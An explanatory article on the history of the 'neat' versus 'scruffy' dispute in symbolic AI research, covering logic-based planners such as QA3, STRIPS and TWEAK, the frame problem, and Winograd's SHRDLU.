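# Neats and scruffies: the dispute in AI research between single formal methods and hand-built knowledge

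## What did "neat" and "scruffy" mean, and where did the words come from?

"Neat" and "scruffy" are nicknames that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) gave one another, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, for two ways of building an intelligent program. A neat bases the program on one formal theory, which in those years usually meant logic, and wants to state and prove what the program can do. A scruffy combines whatever methods work on a task and judges the program by running it. The underlying disagreement was about general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Neats hoped that one good formalism would be enough for all of it. Scruffies expected to need large amounts of specific knowledge, which people would have to supply by hand, and doubted that a few principles could replace it.

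### What AI researchers were building

The first AI programs, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, each did one difficult and well-defined thing, such as proving theorems or playing checkers. Allen Newell, who co-wrote one of the earliest, describes the reaction that followed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983). By the mid-1960s researchers had programs that could do symbolic calculus but none that could handle trivial matters of common sense. So they turned to small made-up puzzles, like working out how a monkey can get at some bananas, and in the 1970s to ordinary language, because understanding even a short story took a surprising amount of everyday knowledge. Others worked on professional tasks. The program DENDRAL inferred the structure of a molecule from mass-spectrometer data, and MYCIN diagnosed illnesses. These were early expert systems, programs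 that give advice in a narrow field from hand-written rules. Writing down what experts or ordinary people know, in a form a program can use, came to be called knowledge engineering.

One candidate for representing information in a program was first-order logic, a formal language of objects, properties, relations and the words "all" and "some", with fixed rules for drawing conclusions. Given the sentences "every dog is an animal" and "Rex is a dog", a program can use these rules to derive "Rex is an animal", and the same code would work for sentences about bolts or bridges. Logic appeals to neats because they can prove in advance that such a system is sound, meaning it draws only conclusions that follow from the sentences it is given, or complete, meaning it can reach every conclusion that follows from them.

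Knowledge in this form is declarative, meaning that it consists of statements that a separate program uses. Procedural knowledge consists of instructions, such as "to find out whether Rex is an animal, look first at the list of dogs." In the early 1970s, the choice between the two produced what Newell calls the closest thing to a public controversy in AI's short history. The logic programs of the day kept their statements in one large pool, treated them all alike, and gave programmers no way to specify how to approach a problem, so the number of combinations to try exploded. Proceduralists proposed building the knowledge into the procedures that would apply it. Newell thought the argument was inconclusive because any computation needs both kinds of knowledge.

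Neural networks, the technique behind most AI today, played little part in the quarrel of the 1970s. A neural network is a set of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. In Newell's account, the people who described intelligence with continuous quantities, and who cared about learning and recognizing patterns, had drifted into electrical engineering by 1965, while the people who thought in symbols and programs became the AI community. At the field's international conference in London in 1971, it was decided to accept no more papers on pure pattern recognition. Neats and scruffies were therefore arguing within a fairly small group, whose members mostly agreed that intelligence was a matter of manipulating symbols.

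Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, recalled that the two approaches were associated with different institutions in a newsgroup thread, *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, by Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996). Researchers at Stanford and, he thought, at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) relied heavily on logic, theorem provers and general-purpose planning methods, under the influence of John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson. Edinburgh, where Robert Kowalski was developing logic as a programming language, leaned the same way. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), under Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the prevailing view was that clean general methods could not work and that each domain needed its own knowledge and know-how.

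Goldstein and Papert, both at MIT, describe the divide in much the same way. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* contrasts a "power" strategy, which looks for better uniform methods of search or deduction, with a "knowledge" strategy, which looks for better ways to express and use many particular facts. They report that a decade of uniform methods had proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems. One of their examples is the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather", in which the feather is probably John's instrument. If "feather" is changed to "funny nose", any five-year-old knows that the nose belongs to the girl. Grammar alone cannot settle this, so the listener has to know something about feathers and noses.

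Yale became the other scruffy center when Roger Schank moved there from Stanford in 1974 to join the social psychologist Robert Abelson. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 4.4*, lists what the group and its allies built: programs that rephrased newspaper reports, made up stories, translated between languages and imitated ideological argument. These tasks looked far closer to the real world than stacking children's blocks, which MIT's programs were then doing. Schank's move from Stanford shows that the division between institutions had exceptions. Sloman adds another, David Marr, who tried to make computer vision neat at MIT in the late 1970s and, in Sloman's judgment, failed.

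### Who coined the words

The earliest known discussion in print is *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (Abelson, 1981), an address to the third annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society in Berkeley. Abelson credits the distinction to "an unnamed but easily guessable colleague of mine", who held that the major clashes in human affairs are between neats and scruffies. The neat wants things to be "orderly and predictable", while the scruffy seeks "the rough-and-tumble of life ...".

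Most readers have guessed Schank. Wardrip-Fruin does, and Nilsson (2010), in his history of the field, writes that Schank apparently used the terms first, in the 1970s, to set his own language programs apart from the more theoretical work of McCarthy and others. (Nilsson had been a prominent neat himself, though in 1983 he told his colleagues that the field needed both.)

The terms apparently predate 1981, but the evidence for this is all recollection. The thread by Engelson and colleagues began in January 1996, when a reader of the newsgroup comp.ai asked who had used the words first. Somebody proposed a 1987 paper on planning by David Chapman. Sean Engelson cited a 1986 title by Eugene Charniak, "A Neat Theory of Marker Passing", and suspected that the terms had been in common speech since the 1970s. Graeme Hirst remembered them from graduate school in the early 1980s. Drew McDermott, writing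 from Yale, had always seen Abelson get the credit and put the date nearer 1980. Minsky also pointed to Abelson's paper but could not recall its year. Dan Fass supplied the full reference and noted that Abelson credits Schank. Sloman, who had heard the Berkeley talk, thought he remembered the same. No one in the thread cited a printed use older than Abelson's.

### A forerunner: the reasoner and the inferencer

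Abelson had been working toward the idea for some years. In *The Reasoner and the Inferencer Don't Talk Much to Each Other*, a paper he presented at a 1975 conference on language processing at MIT, he drew a very similar distinction without using either word. He observed that AI researchers used "reasoning" and "inference" for two separate traditions. Reasoning meant applying logical or mathematical rules to abstract propositions to reach abstract conclusions. In inference, concrete facts were informally matched against large remembered patterns, such as the typical course of a restaurant meal, to reach concrete conclusions.

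He suspected that people have both and connect them badly. He relied on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects read a sketch of Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and judged whether he was more likely a lawyer or an engineer. Some also learned that the sketch was drawn at random from a group that was 70% lawyers and 30% engineers. This should have pulled their answers toward "lawyer", but it made no difference. Subjects who got only the percentages used them correctly, so people understood the statistic but could not combine it with a vivid particular case.

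Abelson noticed that a shopper wheeling groceries to the checkout and a robot arm moving a toy block carry out the same abstract plan. To move an object, the actor and the object must both be at the starting place, and the actor must have a working carrying device with the object in or attached to it. The robot arm meets most of these conditions automatically because its hand is always present and undamaged, but the shopper may have to find a cart. A program that planned at this abstract level could apply what it learned in one setting to the other. As far as Abelson knew, nobody had tried this with Terry Winograd's much-admired blocks program.

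Abelson then imagines that there are no carts, and that the shopper's everyday inferencer asks the abstract reasoner for help. The reasoner works out that any flat, draggable object with a large surface would satisfy the conditions, and recommends pulling the groceries along the floor on the shopper's overcoat. The inferencer objects that the coat will get filthy, and the reasoner replies that this is not its concern. Abelson left open how a machine should combine the two, and proposed the problem as a major item for the next decade of AI. In 1975 he was describing both tendencies in one person, but six years later he was assigning them to different people.

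### Abelson's case for starting scruffy

Abelson's 1981 address begins with the name "cognitive science", which he says joins two conflicting impulses. Those who mainly want to study cognition, the scruffies, find that the world is messy and human purposes are many, so their realistic models of the mind grow "garrulous and intractable". Those who want above all to do science, the neats, isolate an idealized subsystem and model it elegantly but less realistically. Abelson caricatures their motto as "Be exactly wrong, rather than approximately right". The scruffies say that neat work may be science but has nothing to do with cognition, while the neats say that scruffy work may be about cognition but isn't science.

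Abelson thought this went much deeper than a dispute over method. He borrowed the psychologist Silvan Tomkins's contrast between left-wing and right-wing personalities. The left-wing personality finds value and truth in individuals and their reactions to the world, while the right-wing one judges behavior by rules that exist independently of anybody's reactions. Abelson saw the same split in art, politics, religion and child rearing, and said he was exaggerating only slightly when he applied it to the quarrels of cognitive science. It follows that the field had to fuse the two temperaments as well as get linguists, psychologists and programmers to cooperate.

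Fusion could start from either end, and he argued that one end was much better. A neat who tries to become scruffier still cares most about whether a subject is formally tractable, so the steps are "small and timid". Abelson offered two main cases from the social sciences:

- **Kinship terms.** In the 1950s anthropologists found that they could define the words for relatives in many societies by combining a handful of components such as sex and generation. In English, a mother is a direct ancestor, female, one generation up; change the sex and you have a father. They hoped to analyze the rest of language and culture in the same way. Outside kinship terms and pronouns, precious little turned out to be so orderly, and they largely gave up.
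- **Rational decision theory.** The standard model gives each possible outcome of a choice a probability and a utility (a number for how much the person values it), combines them by a strict rule, normally by multiplying each pair and adding up the products, and predicts that people pick the option with the highest total. Experimental subjects overwhelmingly failed to do so. Some defenders of the model responded by training the subjects to obey it, which Abelson could not believe told anyone anything about psychology.

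He was even harsher on linguists who expected the formal analysis of meaning to explain thought. He said this was like trying to understand baseball from the physics of an idealized bat striking an idealized ball. You would learn a lot about trajectories but never find out what a double play is, because the physics doesn't include the rules people invented for the game.

A scruffy who tries to become neater at least starts with a problem worth solving, but may not know how to attack it, or may attack it in a way that other people call sloppy and ad hoc. Abelson took that criticism seriously and spent the rest of the address trying to tidy up his own side. The Yale group's scripts, its data structures for familiar sequences of events, had a reputation for being vague. He replied that scripts had always had tight constraints, which he and Schank had neglected to spell out. Each event in a script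 has to enable or cause the next, and the settings have to connect as real places do. For example, a person can't step off an airplane into a swimming pool.

Abelson also proposed a measure of how easily a reader partway through a text will understand what comes next. P(i) is the probability that sentence i comes next, and F(i) is how easily the reader could process it, given what they expect. The average ease of understanding is the sum of P(i) × F(i) over all the possible next sentences. Suppose there are three, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the reader is well prepared for one (ease 9) and badly prepared for the other two (ease 3). If the reader has prepared for the likely sentence, the average is 7.8. If they have misjudged the situation and prepared for one of the others, it is 3.6. A predictable text is therefore easy only for a reader whose expectations match it, and Abelson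 complained that the neats studied the structure of the text and assumed that the reader's expectations matched it. He then presented a theory of sixteen emotions as clashes between expectations (disappointment, for instance, when everything goes to plan except the outcome), and admitted that his presentation was rather scruffy.

Abelson's examples are real failures, but he chose them, and he passed over formal theories that worked outside their original field. One of these, information theory, began as a theory of communication, and he drew on it for his own measure. His argument also has a larger gap, because kinship analysis and rational decision theory, where they failed, failed as descriptions of people. Someone who wants to build a machine that decides well, whether or not it decides as people do, can accept everything Abelson says about the experiments and still use decision theory.

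### Four questions under two labels

That gap exists because "neat" and "scruffy" combine questions that have separate answers. Newell sorted the history of AI into a table of 36 disputes, with rough dates for each. The parts of neat versus scruffy appear in several entries that begin and end at different times, but the dispute itself has no entry. Poirier (2025) argues in *Neat Versus Scruffy* that the labels survived anyway, partly because researchers could use them to claim authority for a style of design. At least four questions are worth separating.

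Whether to use one method or many is the question closest to general intelligence, and Goldstein and Papert's two strategies were answers to it. Newell dates the corresponding dispute, over search versus knowledge, to 1965–1980, and thinks it broadened the field more than it changed the paradigm. Programs full of specific knowledge repeatedly turned out to contain a general search method too, except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge their builders had put in.

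Neats and scruffies also disagreed about how far a running program could support a theory. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, complained that Schank had never shown his scheme for representing meaning to be "more than a collection of heuristics that happen to work" (quoted in Wardrip-Fruin). To scruffies, a program that could handle real newspaper stories was a good part of the evidence. The difference in standards lasted. In *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (1991) reviewed 150 papers from the 1990 conference and found two methodologies, each incomplete without the other for designing and analyzing AI systems.

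The conference abstract *Pluralizing Logics* pairs neats with the declarative approach, which represents knowledge as statements, and scruffies with the procedural approach, which represents it as procedures. It adds that several researchers of the time tried to cut across these pairings. The programming language Prolog does this, since a logical sentence in Prolog also works as an instruction to the machine. It can also be hard to tell which part of a program holds its knowledge. In the 1960s Abelson built an "ideology machine" that answered questions like a right-wing Cold Warrior; people called it the Goldwater machine, after the Republican senator. He presented it as a general model of ideology that could take any set of beliefs as data. Wardrip-Fruin points out that the procedures were also political. They divided the world into good and bad actors and looked for reasons to deny even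 the smallest good deed by a bad one, so no change of data would have made the program answer like a liberal.

Sources disagree about which side was modeling human psychology. Abelson said that the scruffies were modeling people and that the neats had lost sight of them. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, gives the opposite account in its entry *neats vs. scruffies*, where neats tend to build systems that reason roughly as people report themselves reasoning, and scruffies profess not to care as long as the program works. Each description fits some researchers. Newell and Simon, whom later accounts often place among the neats, set out to model human thought step by step, while many builders of expert systems wanted programs that gave good advice and had no theory of the human mind to test. Newell dated the split between simulating people and engineering a solution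 to the start of AI, in 1955, and saw little sign of it closing. He noticed that hardly anyone changed sides and attributed this to the same deep attitudes that send one person into engineering and another into the social sciences, much as Abelson had said about temperament.

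## How did a logic-based program work, and why was it expected to become general?

In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, England, John McCarthy described a program he had not yet written, called the advice taker. Programs could already prove theorems in logic and geometry, but McCarthy (1960) explained in *Programs with Common Sense* that they used logical sentences only for their subject matter. Their heuristics, the rules of thumb for deciding what to try next, were part of the code. McCarthy wanted the heuristics to be sentences too, so that anyone could improve the program by typing in another statement, even with little idea of how it worked or what information it already held.

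McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to adjust its weights for features of a position, but McCarthy knew of no existing or proposed scheme that could discover an abstract principle of strategy. He reasoned that before a program can learn such a thing, "it must first be capable of being told it". Programmers instruct machines mainly in imperatives, while people instruct each other mainly in declarative sentences, plus a few imperatives to say what they want. Imperatives run faster and require no prior knowledge, but declarative sentences combine with what the listener already knows, and their order matters much less, so afterthoughts are easy to add.

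McCarthy's example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that he is at the desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the county, and that home is walkable and the county is drivable. It has a rule that a person can walk between any two places in a walkable area, and a similar rule for driving that also requires the person to be in the car. From these and a few rules about combining actions, the program should deduce "do(go(desk, car, walking))". When it deduces a sentence that begins with "do", it carries out the action.

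McCarthy deliberately left out the fact that one can drive from home to the airport. A county with n known places would need n(n − 1)/2 such sentences, or 499,500 for a thousand places. A thousand statements, one for each place, that it is in the county, plus one rule about driving, cover all these trips, including ones nobody has thought about. The advice taker was therefore an argument about general intelligence as well as a design for a program. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy, who called the usual way of teaching programs "education by brain surgery", added that people who supply a fact in this form don't have to know what the program will use it for, since the same sentence can serve many purposes.

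The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the Teddington meeting that McCarthy's paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He objected that the example ignored time and distance, and that a taxi might be cheaper. His main question was how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few relevant to the problem. McCarthy had sketched an answer: the program files facts under the goals they help with. It looks first under "want to be at the airport", then under "want to be somewhere", then under "want something". McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arise in an example this small, and that once researchers had solved them, adding complexity would be easy. Oliver Selfridge, who defended McCarthy, cared only whether McCarthy could keep changing the program until it worked, which is close to what the scruffies would say twenty years later.

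Bar-Hillel asked a good question. In 1987 McCarthy still thought the advice taker was far from achievable, especially the plan to write the heuristics as sentences.

### Proof by contradiction

A program that reasons from sentences needs a routine for drawing conclusions. Resolution, which J. Alan Robinson published in 1965, became the usual choice. To prove a statement by resolution, the program adds the statement's denial to the facts and looks for a contradiction.

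The program first rewrites every sentence as a clause, a list of statements joined by "or", any of which can have a "not". "Every dog is an animal" becomes "x is not a dog, or x is an animal", where x can be anything. The program has only one rule of inference, which is that if one clause contains a statement and another contains its denial, it removes both and joins the rest of the two clauses into one. When the statements contain variables, it first looks for values that make them match, a step called unification.

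Suppose the program knows that every dog is an animal and that Rex is a dog, and someone asks whether there are any animals. The proof has five lines:

1. x is not a dog, or x is an animal. (fact)
2. Rex is a dog. (fact)
3. y is not an animal. (the denial: nothing is an animal)
4. y is not a dog. (from lines 1 and 3, with x = y)
5. Contradiction. (from lines 2 and 4, with y = Rex)

The denial is therefore false, so there is an animal. The proof also gives an example, because the program had to set y to Rex to reach the contradiction.

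Robinson proved that resolution can always reach a contradiction if the clauses are inconsistent, so a single short program can in principle prove anything that follows from any set of first-order sentences. If a statement doesn't follow, the search may never stop. Logicians had known since the 1930s that no proof method for first-order logic can avoid this.

### From proofs to plans

Cordell Green, at SRI, realized that a proof could produce a plan as its answer, just as it could produce the name of an animal. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) sets out his method, which relies on the situation calculus, a way of describing change in logic that McCarthy developed with Patrick Hayes. Every fact that can change gets an extra term for the state of the world in which it holds, and an action is a function that turns one state into another. At(box, b, s1) means that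 the box is at place b in state s1. push(b, c, s) stands for the state that results from pushing the box from b to c in state s.

In Green's smallest example, which is slightly simplified here, the program has three facts:

- **A1.** At(box, b, s1).
- **A2.** If At(box, b, s), then At(box, c, push(b, c, s)).
- **A3.** If At(box, c, s), then At(box, d, push(c, d, s)).

The question is whether there is a state in which the box is at d. The program denies it and keeps a record of the values it gives to s along the way:

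| Clause | Source | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| not At(box, d, s) | denial of the goal | s |
| not At(box, c, s) | line above and A3 | push(c, d, s) |
| not At(box, b, s) | line above and A2 | push(c, d, push(b, c, s)) |
| contradiction | line above and A1 | push(c, d, push(b, c, s1)) |

The final answer, read from the inside out, is a plan to start in s1, push the box from b to c, and then push it from c to d.

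Green's program, QA3, used the same prover for very different tasks, with new axioms that Green supplied for each. It answered questions, worked out how a monkey could reach some bananas, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three discs, and wrote a short program that puts two numbers in order. These results were the best evidence so far that one formal method could be general.

However, the results depended heavily on how people wrote the axioms. Several users tried to describe the Tower of Hanoi, and many of their versions produced no solution. QA3 at first failed to produce, in a reasonable time, a program that sorts a whole list, but it succeeded after Green reformulated the problem. Users also had to understand the prover's search strategies, although McCarthy had wanted advisers who needed to know almost nothing about the program. Some users rewrote parts of the code, which took from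 a few minutes to several days.

More general axioms could also slow the search. One of Green's robot problems was to push a box off a platform that the robot could reach only by ramp. A special axiom about ramps gives a quick solution. General axioms about slope, width and clear space also cover a ramp that the robot has to build or tip over first, but the search takes longer. Green warned that a prover with very general axioms might have to rederive a significant part of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem.

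### Why the search grows so fast

Resolution specifies which steps are legal but not which are useful, and every conclusion can be combined with others to produce more. Suppose a program starts with 100 clauses and one pair in ten can combine. The 4,950 possible pairs yield 495 new clauses. The resulting 595 clauses form about 177,000 pairs, and the untried ones yield another 17,000 or so clauses. By the third round the program has about 158 million pairs to consider, nearly all of which a person who knows the subject would ignore.

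Programmers had ways to cut this down. One was to use only steps that descend from the denial of the goal, which kept the program away from facts unrelated to the question. Another was to discard any clause that added nothing to one already in the pool. In the three-disc puzzle, which takes seven moves, QA3 generated 98 clauses and discarded 73, and 12 of the remaining 25 played no part in the proof. This waste was modest, but Green reported that four discs could be much harder and called for more care with the axioms. The filters were also independent of the subject, so they couldn't supply the kind of advice McCarthy had in mind, such as "to get somewhere far away, think about the car first".

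### The frame problem

The rules about pushing give only the box's new position, so the program can't conclude that the door is still open or that the lamp is still on. A person takes this for granted, but a deductive program can use only what follows from its sentences, so somebody has to add a sentence for each thing that each action doesn't change. McCarthy named this the frame problem.

A naive description of m properties and n actions needs up to m × n statements of what does not change. If a robot has to keep track of 100 properties and has 20 actions that each change three of them, the description needs 20 × 3 = 60 statements of what changes and 20 × 97 = 1,940 statements of what stays the same. Each additional action of the same kind requires three more statements of change and 97 of no change.

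Sometimes one axiom can cover many facts, such as Green's axiom that pushing an object leaves every other object where it was. But the program still has to apply the axiom to each fact at every step. If 50 facts matter at the end of a ten-step plan, it may need 500 small proofs just to carry them forward, within a search that is already growing too fast. In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (Raphael, 1970), Green's colleague Bertram Raphael counted this among the method's major disadvantages, along with its sensitivity to the wording of the axioms. Green also pointed out that his axiom was not quite true, because a pushed box can knock into another one.

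People seem to use a general assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic cannot accommodate this assumption, because in such a logic a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Nonmonotonic logic came partly from efforts to add the assumption.

### STRIPS and Shakey

Green had in mind SRI's robot Shakey, a cart with a television camera, a range finder and bumpers. It had no arm, so it could only push things. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published a planner for it called STRIPS, which avoided the frame problem by handling change outside the logic.

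STRIPS describes the world at one moment with a set of logical sentences. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of sentences to delete and a list of sentences to add. For example, the robot must be at a to go from a to b. When it goes, the program deletes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". The program keeps every other sentence without proving anything. The robot with 20 actions needs its 60 statements of change, plus the matching deletions, but none of the 1,940 statements about what stays the same.

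STRIPS also separated two searches that Green had combined. It used a theorem prover only to check whether a goal or precondition was true at a given moment. To choose actions, it used means-ends analysis, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had introduced in their 1959 General Problem Solver. STRIPS looked for an action that would achieve the goal, took that action's preconditions as new goals, and repeated the process.

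This made planning for a robot much more practical, but it was a retreat from the advice taker. The assumption that everything else stays the same is now in the code, where the program can't reason about it and nobody can amend it by adding a sentence. In his 1987 essay McCarthy wrote that "unsuccessful experience" with Green's method had led to more restricted uses of logic, and he gave STRIPS as the example. (The proceduralists turned instead to languages such as PLANNER.)

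### Chapman makes planning neat

Later planners built on the STRIPS description of actions and became more capable and harder to understand. Much of the work concerned goals that interfere with each other. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman presented at the end of his 1973 thesis on a planner called HACKER. Block c is on block a, and block b is beside them on the table. The program has to get a onto b and b onto c, moving one block at a time. If it puts b on c first, a is under both other blocks. If it clears a and puts it on b first, b has a block on top and can't move. The solution is to interleave the steps for the two goals by putting c on the table, then b on c, then a on b. HACKER could do this only with what Sussman called a hack.

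In 1975 Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH solved such problems by leaving the steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. Sacerdoti admitted that he had developed its basic operations "in an ad hoc fashion". Some years later David Chapman, an MIT student, wanted a planner as a component of another program and decided to copy NOAH. He read Sacerdoti's report four times and made three misconceived attempts before he had a working planner, and even then he had "no idea why" it worked.

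*Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985), an MIT report that became a journal article in 1987, described planning research as "mainly scruffy" and said that scruffy research is hard to duplicate. Chapman didn't blame anyone for this. He thought researchers at the frontier would make no progress if they waited until they understood what they were doing, but that it was hard to know whether they had made any until somebody tidied up their work. He therefore thought neat and scruffy work on a subject should alternate.

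Chapman's own program, TWEAK, builds a plan out of steps with preconditions and effects, and it leaves their order open for as long as possible. It repeatedly picks a condition that the plan does not yet guarantee and finds something that makes it true before it is needed, either the initial situation or a step, which TWEAK adds if necessary. If another step might undo the condition in the meantime, TWEAK can move that step earlier or later, choose the objects involved so that they don't conflict, or rely on a further step that restores the condition.

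On the Sussman anomaly, TWEAK starts with "put a on b" and "put b on c" in no particular order. Putting a on b would cover b, which has to be clear before it can move, so "put b on c" must come first. Block a also has to be clear, so TWEAK adds "put c on the table". Putting b on c would prevent that move, so "put c on the table" must come before "put b on c". The only order left, which solves the problem, is to put c on the table, then b on c, then a on b.

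These repairs come from a theorem that specifies exactly when a condition holds in every possible completion of an unfinished plan. Ten unordered steps can run in 3,628,800 orders, but Chapman's test covers them all by checking about 10³ = 1,000 combinations. He used the theorem to prove that any plan TWEAK returns is correct, and that no plan exists if TWEAK reports failure or runs forever. He also found that HACKER, NOAH and the other general-purpose planners for multiple goals had all worked in substantially the same way, although their code looked very different.

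Chapman's paper contained a mistake, which Kambhampati and Nau (1996) analyze in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*. He gave a second test, for whether a condition could hold in some completion, and wrongly assumed that it mirrored the first. The first test, which TWEAK depends on, is still valid. Neats could reasonably cite this as an advantage of their approach, since precise claims let other people determine exactly which results an error affects.

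### What the theorems cost

Chapman's other theorems are less encouraging for a general planner. He showed how to turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a TWEAK planning problem whose solution is a record of the machine's run. Since no procedure can decide in every case whether a Turing machine halts, none can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Chapman noted that this result is weaker than it sounds. The proof requires an infinite initial situation to represent the tape, and it shows that the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long, not that each planning decision is hard.

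The larger problem is that TWEAK's actions are too simple. An action must have the same effects in every situation, and its description has to list all of them. TWEAK can't represent a block that has room for two others, because each placement would have to reduce the remaining space by one. It also can't infer that when a robot moves a block to another room, anything on top of the block moves too. Chapman called the program "almost useless as a real-world planner".

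Richer descriptions of actions would fix this, but the efficient test doesn't work with them. If effects can depend on circumstances, or follow indirectly from other effects, checking whether a condition is guaranteed in a partly ordered plan becomes NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody had found one. With effects that depend on circumstances, planning from a finite initial situation is also undecidable. A planner could avoid the slow check by fixing the order of steps from the start, but Chapman believed, without a proof, that the extra backtracking would take just as long.

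Chapman saw three possible responses. Researchers could hope that practical problems are easier than the worst case, though he doubted this and thought only experiments could settle it. They could accept planners that are sometimes wrong. Or they could give up some generality and write a separate test for each common kind of structure, such as a resource that some actions use up and others replenish. Chapman preferred the last option and admitted that it was somewhat scruffy.

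These theorems still allow a planner that does well on most of the problems people care about, just as programming languages are useful even though no method can tell for every program whether it will halt. But neats had also hoped to prove in advance that one efficient method would be enough for every domain, and Chapman's results were strong evidence against that. He suggested that planning in general is just computation in general, and that looking for a solution to "the planning problem" makes no more sense than looking for one to "the computation problem".

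### Hayes's everyday physics

A logic-based program can be no more general than the facts it is given, and the planners had very few. In 1978 Patrick Hayes, who had worked with McCarthy on the situation calculus, proposed to supply such facts on a large scale. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" called for a formal theory of what ordinary people know about the physical world, such as that water runs out of a cracked cup. The theory was to cover the whole range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail and in one framework. Hayes preferred first-order logic or an extension of it, but cared mainly that every expression should have a clear meaning.

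Hayes also wanted many axioms for each concept. A symbol called "inside" could mean many things if it appears in only two axioms, but far fewer if dozens connect it to containers, openings, liquids and movement. He expected the concepts to fall into clusters, including shape, support, forces and movement, and liquids. He worked out the liquids cluster in a companion paper. He imagined a committee whose members would each formalize one cluster and meet from time to time to fit the pieces together.

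Hayes wanted to put off writing programs until the theory was largely complete. He feared that a working program would persuade its builders that they had described the world correctly, even though they had made small compromises to get it to run in reasonable time. This nearly reversed the scruffies' standard. His plan also left open Bar-Hillel's old question of how a machine would find the facts it needed. Hayes thought the content of the theory could be separated fairly cleanly from decisions about how to use it, though he granted that this was not obvious. Many researchers admired the manifesto, but few took up the work, and the committee never met.

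## How did a program built from hand-made knowledge work?

Hayes wanted to describe the everyday world before anyone wrote programs about it. The scruffies instead picked a small piece of the world, wrote a program for it, and supplied whatever knowledge the program turned out to need. One of the most admired results was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT. It holds a typed conversation in English about a table, a box, and some toy blocks and pyramids that a simulated robot hand moves on a screen.

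Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding*, started from the failure of machine translation, which he blamed on the computer's lack of knowledge about the subject. In his example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the reason is that "they" advocated revolution, it means the women. A translator into French has to choose between a masculine and a feminine "they". Grammar doesn't determine the choice, so the translator has to know something about councilmen and revolutionaries.

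### Facts as small programs

Winograd took the proceduralists' side against resolution provers, which he thought ignored an important part of what people know, which is how to figure things out. He used a shortened version of PLANNER that he had helped to write. Carl Hewitt had designed the original language at MIT. PLANNER stores simple facts as assertions and more complex ones as small programs called theorems. For example, "All humans are fallible" becomes an instruction: to show that X is fallible, show that X is human.

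Suppose a PLANNER program has a theorem that all humans are fallible and three facts: Turing is human, Socrates is human, and Socrates is Greek. Someone asks whether there is a fallible Greek. To find something fallible, the program uses the theorem and looks for a human. It finds Turing, then tries to show that Turing is Greek and fails. Because PLANNER keeps a record of its choices, the program can return to the last one, try Socrates instead, and succeed.

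A theorem can also contain advice about the search, such as to try certain theorems first, to use only those, or to give up on a goal. This makes it very hard to establish what a PLANNER program can prove. Winograd accepted this, and even suggested that completeness might be a bad property. He thought that a complete prover would have to try every possible way of proving something false, while a person would have the sense to stop.

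Winograd wanted people to be able to add facts without knowing what would use them, as in McCarthy's plan. A PLANNER theorem about building houses can require proof that an object is sturdy without naming the program that should supply it. If somebody later writes a new test of sturdiness, every theorem that requires this proof will use the test automatically. He therefore described PLANNER as a uniform notation too, but one for procedures.

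### "Pick up a big red block"

This is the first command in Winograd's sample conversation. The big red block has a green one on top of it, which the command does not mention. SHRDLU carries it out roughly as follows:

1. The grammar, which is also a set of programs, finds a command and a noun group, "a big red block". As it finds each piece, it calls other programs to check that the piece makes sense.
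2. The definitions of the words build a description, starting from the noun and working backward. "Block" contributes a test that X is a block, and "red" a test that X is red. The definition of a word like "big" can examine the description so far, because a big flea is still smaller than a little elephant.
3. The command becomes a goal: pick up something that fits the description. Only now does a separate routine choose the object. It prefers one that is easy to reach and drops its preferences if nothing satisfies them.
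4. Picking up a block means grasping it and raising the hand. The grasping program checks that the hand is empty and then sets the goal of clearing the red block's top.
5. The clearing program finds the green block and calls a program to get rid of it. That program tries the table first, and another finds a large enough space there.
6. The hand has to grasp the green block to move it, so the grasping program runs again inside its own first run. Nothing is on the green block, so the program can plan to move it and let go.
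7. The first run resumes. The red block is now clear, and the program plans to grasp it and raise the hand.

The hand moves only when the whole plan is ready. If the green block's new position gets in the way of a later step, PLANNER can back up and put it somewhere else. SHRDLU also stores part of this tree of goals, which lets it explain its actions. Winograd asked why it had picked up a small pyramid, and kept asking why after each answer. The program's answers moved up the tree from getting rid of the pyramid to clearing a cube to building a stack, and the last one was "Because you asked me to."

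Winograd wrote the grammar, the definitions of about 200 words and the programs about blocks by hand. In a memory of roughly 80,000 machine words, the grammar and the rules for interpreting sentences took up 22,500, the dictionary and the knowledge of blocks 16,500, and the description of the scene 2,500. His main published test was a conversation of more than 40 exchanges, with replies taking 5 to 20 seconds each. The conversation includes pronouns, ambiguous phrases and questions about earlier events. Winograd also defines a new word, "steeple", in English, and SHRDLU then builds one. He took SHRDLU's success as evidence that grammar, meaning and reasoning have to work together at every step, and he hoped that the same techniques would help with vision, mathematics and games.

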